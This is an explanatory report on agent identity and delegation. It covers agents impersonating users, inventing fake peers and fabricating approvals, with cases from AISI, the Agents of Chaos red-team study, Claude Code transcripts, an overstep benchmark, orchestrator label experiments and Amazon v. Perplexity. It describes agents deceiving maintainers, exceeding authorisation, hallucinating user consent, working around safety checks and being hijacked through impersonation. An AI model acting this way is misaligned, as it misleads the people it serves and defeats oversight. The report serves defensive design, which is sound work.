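# Stopping AI agents from impersonating users or fabricating other agents

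## What identity checks can and cannot prove

Identity checks are how people and computer systems decide who is behind a message, a login or a payment. Engineers designed the common ones, such as passwords, fingerprints and single sign-on, for human users. AI agents now work through the same accounts and channels, so an agent can pass as the person it works for, and one party can invent others who seem to agree with it.

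*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in a simulated environment, modelled on a real case, in which a programmer asked an agent why some code would not compile and let it consult an online forum. The agent posted a reply there from the programmer's own account, including sensitive code, and then returned with the correct fix. To other readers of such a forum, the reply would look like the programmer's own.

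In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when one of the agents under test offered malicious code to a public software project on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent then created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, refused.

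A password check would not have caught either case. The forum account was genuine, and the agent had access to it. The invented colleagues also had working accounts, but there was not a separate person behind each one.

### Some terms

An *agent* is an AI model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. The word comes from the law of agency, where an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. A *peer* is another participant of the same standing, such as a fellow agent, a reviewer or a voter.

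A *credential* is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password or access token. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

*Impersonation* means presenting oneself as someone else, or one's message as someone else's. *Delegation* means acting for a principal while remaining visible as a separate party. The forum reply was impersonation even though the agent worked for the programmer. If the agent had posted under its own name, marked as the programmer's assistant, other readers would have known who wrote the reply, though the programmer still would not have asked for it.

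### Five questions inside "who is this?"

When a human customer logs in to a bank, one check usually settles several matters at once, because one body comes with one set of wishes and a limited supply of passports. With agents these matters come apart:

1. *Who holds this key?* Anyone with a copy of a house key can open the front door, burglars included.
2. *Whose authority is in use?* A neighbour collects your parcel with a signed note from you. The clerk can see that the neighbour is someone else, and that you sent them.
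3. *What software is running?* An unbroken inspector's seal on a petrol pump shows that nobody has opened the meter since the inspection.
4. *How many independent parties are there?* A petition carries forty names, all in the same handwriting.
5. *Is this what the principal wanted?* You send someone out with your bank card to buy milk, and they come home with a television. The card and the PIN were both genuine.

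The clearest thing cryptography can prove is possession of a key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier chooses a message *c*, the agent computes a signature σ = Sign(K⁻¹, *c*) with its secret key K⁻¹, and the verifier checks σ against the public key K registered under the agent's identifier. Knowing the identifier is no help without the secret key. A successful check proves only that the party at the other end can use that key. Keys are easy to copy, and *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy from another. The paper cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own, though these figures deserve some caution because the survey was by a software vendor, Gravitee. If ten agents share a key, a valid signature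 does not show which of them produced it.

Verifying an agent's authority takes more information than verifying its identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which human user the agent acts for, and whether that user permitted the specific action. One way to do this is to issue an access token with separate fields for the user and the agent. In the older practice, the agent reuses the user's own token, so the service cannot tell from the token that an agent is involved.

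An agent's authority also changes over time, and its credential may not reflect the change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defines what an agent may do at a given moment as the narrowest of several limits, including any contract between the parties, the authority left after each step of delegation, and the agent's current legal status. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would use chains of delegation to find someone answerable for an action. Investigators would start from the signature on the action and follow the tokens back to a master key and the human behind it. This would be valuable, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove such a chain at the third or fourth handover. Finding the responsible human also does not establish whether that person wanted the action.

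*Attestation* is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of what software a machine is running. It does not show whose instructions that software is following. In a *prompt injection*, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction. This does not change the program, so, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the hardware will correctly confirm that the original code is running while the agent carries out a stranger's orders.

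Counting distinct parties is harder than registering identities. In a *Sybil attack*, one party presents many identities as if they were independent participants, and all of their signatures can be valid. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls unique registration only half of the problem and says the harder half is stopping a single operator from spawning many agents that look independent. Some systems for humans tie each account to a body or to a web of acquaintances, but an agent has no body, and copying one costs almost nothing.

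Even agents with truly separate owners can be less independent than they look. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Ten reviewers from ten companies may therefore provide fewer than ten independent opinions.

Credentials are least useful for establishing what the principal wants. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them, each with a list of actions outside the assignment. They deliberately left those actions technically possible, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents took at least one listed action in 19.2% of runs. The rate was nearly the same among completed runs (19.1%), and more reasoning effort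 barely changed it.

Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that agents overstep in roughly one delegated task in five. That seems too high for everyday use, because the tasks are based on known failures and each puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. But the count also misses any overstep that was not on the list. The result does show that an agent can have working access, finish the job, and still do something its user never authorised.

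### Three possible culprits

When a false message arrives from a valid account, the recipient usually cannot tell who is responsible. This matters a good deal because the possible culprits hold different secrets.

An outsider may have deceived the agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that agents often judge who is speaking from the conversation and from role descriptions, whereas older distributed systems would require cryptographic proof. Signed messages help because the outsider does not have the key, but only if the agent, or preferably the software around it, refuses unsigned instructions.

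Signatures cannot stop an operator from running many agents and passing them off as a crowd, because the operator holds every key legitimately. Human conspiracies need willing recruits, but Otsuka and colleagues observe that an operator with agents needs only computing power.

Or the agent may have deceived without anyone asking it to. AISI says it never instructed its agent to deceive, and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the models' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

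The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues provides a second reason to treat the agent itself as a possible culprit. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Even a perfect filter against outsiders would not prevent the ordinary cases. The agent in those cases already has its principal's access, so the defence must be somewhere the agent does not control, such as with the principal or a service that checks each action before carrying it out.

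### A test for defences

Many identity checks work because deception is tedious for people. A useful test of a defence is therefore whether it still works against an agent that can open accounts, write convincing text, run code, spend money and read any secret within its reach.

Agents already have these abilities. AISI's agent opened accounts and wrote messages meant to persuade real people. Commercial coding agents routinely run commands. Agents can also pay for things. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

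Agents can access secrets without being attacked. One agent in the Zhang benchmark was asked to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. While looking for it, the agent listed the running processes and environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords), searched the home directory outside its workspace, and read a private finance file.

Some defences fail the test outright. An agent can imitate a colleague's writing style, and it can read a password stored in a readable file. Other defences partly pass. Otsuka and colleagues describe a *token vault*, a separate service that keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. When the agent needs to use a service, the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token valid for that one use. Copying the reference therefore gives an agent nothing of lasting use. The agent can still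 ask the vault to send a message its user would hate, because the vault protects the credentials but doesn't check whether the user wanted the action.

### Honest computation

Many proposals implicitly assume *honest computation*, meaning that participants run the prescribed program and report truthfully on themselves. The Agent Card, part of a Google protocol for communication between agents, is an example. It is a small public file that gives an agent's name, its address and what it can do. The publisher can sign the file to show that nobody has altered it, but the publisher also writes the contents, and no third party vouches for them. A malicious operator can therefore publish any card it likes. Among cooperating firms, the card may still be adequate.

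Designers who expect dishonest participants consider what a participant could gain by lying, and try to make the lie detectable, useless or expensive. Computer scientists have built voting protocols of this sort since the 1980s. These typically guarantee a correct result as long as the liars stay below some fraction of the participants, often a third. The guarantee holds only if each participant is counted only once. An operator who can add identities at will can exceed any such fraction, so these protocols can fail when nobody controls how many identities each party has.

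Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the log of what its agents did. They note that the signature commits the organisation to the record but does not prove that the recorded actions took place. An honest signer's log is a history of what happened, but even a dishonest signer's log is useful because investigators can later hold it against the signer.

### Who makes the rules

Whether honesty is a reasonable assumption depends largely on who governs the agents. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

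In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. It can give each running copy of an agent its own identifier, tie that identifier to a named member of staff, log every action and shut the agent down. The organisation knows how many agents it has because it started them. An agent without permission for some action can still ask a more privileged agent to do it, and the privileged agent may assume the request was already approved. The remedy is to check authority again at every sensitive step, which a single organisation can require of all its agents.

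Organisations that share rules cannot inspect or switch off each other's agents, but they can agree on a common identity register, signed logs, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes. Reid and colleagues illustrate the need with a hypothetical buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 midway through a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Every identity involved is genuine. Inside one company a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

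No one governs an open environment as a whole. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer, and an agent that cheats can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile. A deploying organisation can limit its agent's tools and goals so that being fooled does little harm, though this makes the agent less useful. It can also join voluntary identity standards, but these cover only those who adopt them. Other defences must handle the remaining risk from strangers by making extra identities harder to obtain, tying identities to distinct humans, or drawing on networks of trust and records of past conduct.

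Organisations can easily misjudge which setting applies. A company that built its customer-service agent to talk to people leaves the single-organisation setting as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it. AISI ran every agent in its exercise, but it had left internet access open, and the maintainer had no prior knowledge of the colleagues the agent invented.

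## Agents of Chaos and approvals that no user gave

An agent that takes messages from several people has to tell its owner apart from everyone else, often from little more than a name and some text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how six agents handle this and other problems. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat channels, tools and a lasting memory. Each had an email account, a connection to the group chat service Discord, and a virtual machine where it could run commands freely. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

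Agents of Chaos aimed to find failures, and one counterexample is enough to show that an agent can fail. Its eleven main case studies therefore give no failure rates.

In the eighth, a tester kept asking an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash stopped cooperating with that account and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The tester then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Anyone can change a display name on Discord, but the user ID stays the same, and Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

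The tester, still under the name Chris, then opened a new private channel with Ash. Neither the earlier conversation nor Ash's suspicion carried over. Ash took the tester for its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages, and began preparing to shut the system down. On the tester's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its own name, and reassigned administrative access.

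Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID, as well as the display name, into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check a sender's ID against it in every channel. They consider this only a partial fix. It depends on Discord's permanent IDs, and an agent that works across many platforms may not have equally stable IDs to check on each.

The setup has two further weaknesses that a user ID would not fix. First, OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, where the ID would be stored, so someone could persuade an agent to overwrite it. Second, checking the owner's identity protects only what the agent reserves for its owner, and outsiders often did not need to impersonate anyone. Another tester, who never claimed to be Chris, got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine of them.

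### One stream of text

Ash made the right comparison in one channel but skipped it in the next. No software required the check, so it depended on what the model happened to do. With ordinary access control, if a program lacks permission to delete a file, the operating system refuses every time, however the request is worded.

A language model has a single input, a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The software around the model, often called the *harness*, assembles that sequence from the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and reasoning, and tool results such as web pages. It inserts markers between these parts to label each one's role as system, user, assistant or tool. The model predicts the next token, the harness adds it to the end, and the process repeats.

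Developers train models to give the roles different authority. System instructions outrank the user's, and a model should use what a tool returns without following any instructions in it. But a role marker is only another token in the sequence. Training determines how strongly it influences the model, and the rest of the text can weaken that influence.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way to measure that competition. In normal conversations, text labelled as the user's also sounds like a user, so it is hard to tell whether a model relies on the label or the writing style. To separate the two, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in turn in the five role labels they studied (the four above, plus one for the model's private reasoning). They then trained a simple classifier, a *role probe*, on the model's internal state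 *h*ₜ at each token *t* to estimate P(role | *h*ₜ), the probability that the state belongs to a given role. Because the wording was identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With correct labels, the passages of private reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, and with every label removed they still scored 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's, the style of these passages overrode the label, and they scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

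This also affected what agents did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through text planted in tool output, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least role confusion and 70% of the time where it found the most. Models resist many simple injections, but Ye and colleagues think this is largely because the models have memorised what known attacks look like, so a new wording can get through.

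The probe results suggest an explanation for Ash's second mistake. The new channel had a familiar name and an owner's tone, and there was no earlier message from the tester to contradict them. But the results come from other models, while Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Messages the user never wrote

If a model identifies speakers partly by style, it could in principle mistake its own words for someone else's. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to describe very similar mistakes.

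One of them was the programmer Gareth Dwyer. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) says he asked the agent to run a local preview of an article and list the five worst errors. The agent found five real errors, then wrote itself a message saying they were intentional and ending with "Please deploy". It published the article with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that he had written the message.

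He lost nothing, because the agent could correct the text and publish again. He had switched off the permission prompts that normally interrupt such actions, so nothing stopped the deployment. That doesn't explain why the agent thought he had ordered it.

More reports followed in April. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong forum post, describes agents that were monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, an agent would write itself a message beginning with "Human:", sometimes asking for a change in how it monitored the run, and would then make the change. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a case in which the agent asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and took its own question as approval. In another case, the agent told itself to tear down a rented H100, an expensive AI processor, and then attributed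 the instruction to the user.

Dwyer at first blamed the harness. On this account, the software labels some of the model's internal text as the user's, so the model has good reason to insist that the user said it. Permission settings would not fix this, because the record of who said what would be false.

Similar harness faults did exist. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed one in which Claude Code treated scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where software decides most permission questions, these could approve a pending action even though nobody had typed anything. An Anthropic postmortem describes an unrelated bug that spring, which kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent seemed forgetful and made odd tool choices. Users could easily have blamed the model, and the faulty change had passed several human and automated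 code reviews.

The other explanation is that the model is at fault. Models learn from text containing both sides of conversations, so they can write the user's side as readily as their own. Normally the harness stops the model when it produces the marker that ends its turn. If the model writes a plausible user reply as plain text before producing that marker, the harness doesn't stop it, and the model reads the reply back on the next step. Ye and colleagues' results suggest how the model might then mistake the reply for the user's, even though it is labeled as the model's own.

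Several details favour this second account. After Dwyer's follow-up article spread, readers reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. A user of Cursor, another company's coding tool, complained of it in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. Cursor also offers Claude models, so that complaint alone can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against a bug found only in Claude Code. Some readers also noticed that the mix-ups tended to come late in very long conversations, which a simple labelling bug would not obviously explain.

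In one transcript from the LessWrong discussion, an agent asked whether it should commit its work. A background task then finished, and the message "Yes, please commit" appeared. Claude Code displayed this message with the symbol it puts beside the model's output. When the user replied that they hadn't typed it, their reply had a different symbol. So at least the part of the harness that draws the screen attributed the message to the right author, but the model may have received something different from what the user saw.

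The timing suggests both explanations may be partly right. The agent asked a question, and a notice that a background task had finished gave it another turn before the user answered. An answer naturally came next, and the model supplied one. The monitoring loops had the same structure, with the agent starting turn after turn and no human present.

A July 2026 fix from Anthropic is consistent with this reading. Notifications from background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, which the company says prevents the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The release notes do not give the cause of the fabrications. The fix adds text for the model to read, so it still depends on the model taking that text into account.

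Newer models seem to make this mistake less often. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's previous models to hallucinate inputs. But it was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. In rare cases during internal use, it also worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

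A LessWrong commenter raised the more worrying possibility that training teaches agents to invent approvals. Training rewards an agent both for finishing tasks and for following instructions, and these sometimes conflict. An agent can remove the conflict by imagining that the user gave it permission to skip a failing test. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it did, false approvals would be most common where the agent had most to gain from them.

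### When the name is a model's name

Agents also rely on displayed names when they deal with one another. In many systems one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides a job among *subagents* and decides whose answer to use. It usually sees a label naming the model each subagent runs on.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on how much these labels matter. In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could call on four subagents. The researchers gave one subagent a risky private goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and left the other three working for the user. They could change the displayed label independently of the model behind it. Eight models served as orchestrators, some under more than one harness, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

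The largest effect came from labels indicating whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own *family*, meaning the same developer's line of models. With truthful labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. Reversing the labels raised this to 74.6%.

Reversing the family labels had less effect on whether the system acted on a risky response than on whether it obtained one. The share of tasks in which the risky response governed what the system did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. In one such run, the user wanted to free some disk space. An outside subagent labelled as family ran a cleaning script that deleted every cache directory, while the real family member had only inspected the script. The orchestrator had the result checked after the deletion.

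In the paper's worked examples, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the label, so part of the threefold jump may come from the subagents themselves. The direction is still believable, because orchestrators also showed favouritism under other conditions. In mixed groups, the subagent from the orchestrator's true family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would give it.

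Averaged across the systems, orchestrators also acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent's evidence contradicted it. When they asked all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. They hid the labels, certified them as genuine, or required a check before any change to the workspace. The table gives their score for the harm left at the end of a run. A higher score means more harm.

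| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels certified | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Certifying the labels raised final harm under all three harnesses, though the increase under OpenClaw was tiny. The researchers attribute this to certification making the labels more credible while the orchestrator kept using them for the wrong purpose. An accurate label of which model a subagent runs on doesn't show whether its advice is safe.

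Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three, improving scores in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure. It made orchestrators noticeably better at spotting risks but reduced final harm with only one harness. Hiding a misleading cue removes one reason to trust the wrong subagent, but the orchestrator still needs a better reason to trust the right one. Mao and colleagues conclude that the subagent allowed to act should be chosen based on evidence, before an action becomes irreversible.

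### Moving the decision out of the text

The most direct remedy for Ash's mistake is to have software compare the IDs. The owner's Discord ID would go in a setting that the agent cannot edit. When someone requested a shutdown, ordinary code would compare the sender's ID with the stored one and refuse if they differed. The result would not depend on the display name, the tone of the message or whether the channel was new.

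This works well for commands that go straight to the software. It is harder when the agent reads messages from five people and then decides on its own to delete a file, because the software can't easily tell whose request led to the deletion. A cautious design can require a fresh command from the owner's account for a short list of serious actions, whatever the agent has been reading. Even then, a fixed ID identifies only the account, so someone who has stolen the owner's account, or an agent that can post from it, still passes the check.

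Approvals that the model writes itself need a different remedy, which is to store approvals outside the conversation. When the user presses a button to approve an action, the harness can record who approved which action and when, in a place the model cannot write to. The harness then checks for that record before carrying out the action. The text "yes, please commit" in the transcript creates no record, whether the model or an attacker wrote it.

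Anthropic now does roughly this for messages between a user's separate Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*, a message from another session never counts as the user's consent and cannot answer a permission prompt. If the receiving agent needs permission to act on the message, the user sees the usual prompt. The harness can enforce this by checking how each message arrived, without having to assess how it sounds.

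Such a record is only as reliable as the code that writes it. The June bug was in that code, and it made the harness count automatic messages as keyboard input. The agent must also be unable to alter the record. The July release that changed the notifications also added a rule to stop agents in auto mode from tampering with the files that store their transcripts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions, and that over time they stop paying close attention to these prompts. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own prose. The designers removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the second model to make a bad decision.

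This arrangement could have caught Dwyer's deployment if the harness had recorded "Please deploy" as the agent's own line. The second model would then have seen a request for a local preview followed by an attempt to publish, with no approval in between. If the harness had recorded the line as the user's, the second model would have treated the false approval as real. Whether this defence would have worked therefore depends on which of the two explanations is right.

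A related problem is that subagents receive the orchestrator's instructions as user messages, so any task they are given appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic addresses this by running the check when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the system can still detect that the idea came from an agent.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions, which is a small sample. In these misses, the second model usually identified the danger but treated the user's approval of something else as covering the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An approval record should therefore name the exact action the user approved.

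For the most serious actions, the software can ask the owner to confirm through a separate channel, which engineers call *out-of-band confirmation*. Some banks do this by asking customers to approve card payments on their phones. If Ash's harness had worked this way, the shutdown request on Discord would have sent a confirmation request to the real Chris's phone, and the tester could not have proceeded without that phone.

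The second channel has to be one the agent cannot use. A code sent by email is no protection if the agent reads the owner's email, and one of the agents in the Shapira study managed its owner's mailbox. A browser prompt is similarly weak if the agent controls the browser.

The question also has to show what will happen. If the agent writes the description, it can describe a deletion as a tidy-up, so the harness should display the command itself. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) list two related changes made in autumn. Users can no longer approve a recently blocked action that they cannot read in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short. In the company's Cowork cloud sessions, an add-on script can no longer replace a user's answer to the agent's question.

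An unanswered approval request must also count as a refusal. When Claude Code holds a message from another session for approval, it drops the message if nobody answers within a time limit, five minutes by default. If a system went ahead after the timeout instead, an agent working overnight would be as free to act as one that invents its own approvals.

People approve almost everything when asked constantly, so out-of-band confirmation suits a few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing, paying, deleting and handing over control. It protects only the owner's side of the exchange. The operators of a shop or forum that the agent visits cannot see who pressed which button, and they see only the user's account unless the agent presents an access token that names it separately.

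## Amazon v. Perplexity and delegated access

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped from customers' accounts without identifying itself. The agent, called the Assistant, is built into Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which looked like Google Chrome to Amazon's servers. The Assistant can search Amazon, fill a basket and pay while the user is logged in.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Perplexity released its Comet browser. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, dates it to November 2024, when a Perplexity feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. According to the letter, Perplexity released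 a new version that got around the block within 24 hours.

### How an agent passes for a customer

A browser sends a short piece of text naming itself, the *user-agent string*, with each request. Amazon wanted Comet to use this string to show when the agent was active. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon also said the string would let it block the agent, so Perplexity had a reason not to identify the agent this way.

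Posing as Chrome can have an innocent purpose. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that some websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise, so the small browsers Vivaldi and Brave often identify themselves as Chrome. Chrome's own identifying string includes the names of older rivals. Unlike an AI agent, though, Vivaldi normally has a person clicking the buttons. Any program can also set its string to any text, so a site can't rely on the string to verify which program is connecting.

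Comet's agent also didn't need a stolen password, because it works inside the customer's own browser. When the customer logs in, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, a small secret that the browser sends back with every later request, including the agent's. The AI model never has to see the cookie. Perplexity says that users' credentials stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

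### What each side wanted

Amazon argued that it must be able to see agents to monitor them and restrict the harmful ones. In his letter, Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection and steal data. He also complains that the agent may not pick the best price and does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

Perplexity argued that the agent belongs to the user. In a November 2025 post, which Sneos (2025) reproduced, the company wrote that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". It said the assistant visits a site with the user's credentials and permissions and can do only what the user can. It also argued that websites have no right to treat customers differently based on which AI they choose.

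Both companies also had money at stake. Amazon sells sponsored places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, and it has its own shopping assistants. Its complaint about the shopping experience seems weak, since people who use Comet have chosen that experience over Amazon's. The security complaint is stronger, because a customer can choose an agent without knowing how easily strangers can mislead it.

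### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. The federal act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The courts therefore had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers and whose permission counted.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the agent out while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. Amazon had cited an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which Facebook won against a company that kept using the site with users' permission after Facebook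 had told it to stop.

The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). A three-judge panel threw it out on 4 August.

The panel's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser on the user's computer to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found the clearest explanation of this in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. The judges held that the law concerns access by a person, and that this person is the customer, who uses the Assistant as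 a tool. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops as soon as someone cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the customer cannot be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model inside the browser. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would object just as much. But the same post describes a case that favours Amazon, in which a browser company sends its own commands through a customer's browser without any request from the customer. Those commands would also reach Amazon from the customer's computer with the customer's cookie, so neither the computer nor the cookie proves who is in charge.

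The panel left open whether a company counts as accessing a site if it controls its agent more closely or if its servers contact the site directly. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. In a footnote, the panel left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead.

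Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The August decision concerned only a temporary order, so it did not finally settle whether Perplexity had broken any law.

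Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, saying that it also failed to identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use it without seeing it. That would protect the password, much as a token vault does, but it would not help Amazon recognize that an agent was shopping.

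### A token with two names

Engineers can give a shop this information with an *access token*, a credential that lets a program use an account without the password. For example, when a user allows a calendar app to read their email account, they usually log in with the email provider and approve a list of permissions, and the provider's login server gives the app a token. Most such systems follow a family of standards called OAuth.

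One of these standards, RFC 8693, covers how a program can exchange one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2020. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user to the service that receives it, from delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the program. Perplexity's description of an ideal assistant is close to the standard's definition of impersonation, although Comet used the customer's cookie rather than a token of this kind.

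Suppose Maria lets an agent fill her basket at an online shop. A delegation token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "shop-basket",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "basket:write",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent" }
}
```

The login server named in "iss" issued the token for the basket service named in "aud". The "sub" field, short for subject, gives the account in use, and "act", short for actor, gives the party using it. The "scope" field allows only changes to the basket. The long number is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on 5 December 2026.

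Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the shop would see only Maria. With it, the shop can let the agent fill the basket but ask Maria to pay. The agent cannot delete its own name, because the login server signs the whole token and any change invalidates the signature.

To get the token, the agent sends the login server one token representing Maria and another representing itself. The server checks that the agent may act for her and then issues the combined token. Maria's own token can include a "may_act" field naming who may act for her.

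Now suppose the shopping agent passes part of the job to a second agent that compares prices. The "act" field of the new token would be:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "price-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent" }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Under RFC 8693, the shop must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow access. The earlier names are there for information. If the shop has banned the shopping agent but not the price agent, it should not reject this token because the shopping agent is named inside it. The login server has to apply the ban before it issues the token.

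The inner names can still help someone investigate a bad order. But the last login server signs the whole history, and the agents do not sign their own links, so an investigator has to trust that server and whatever it accepted from others. This is manageable inside one company, but across several it leads to the gap that Otsuka and colleagues found at the third or fourth handover.

Delegation tokens also require the shop's cooperation, and Amazon has little reason to set up a login process for agents it wants to keep out. There is also little reason for an agent to ask for access if it expects a refusal. Comet could instead use the cookie already in the browser.

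### Signing web requests

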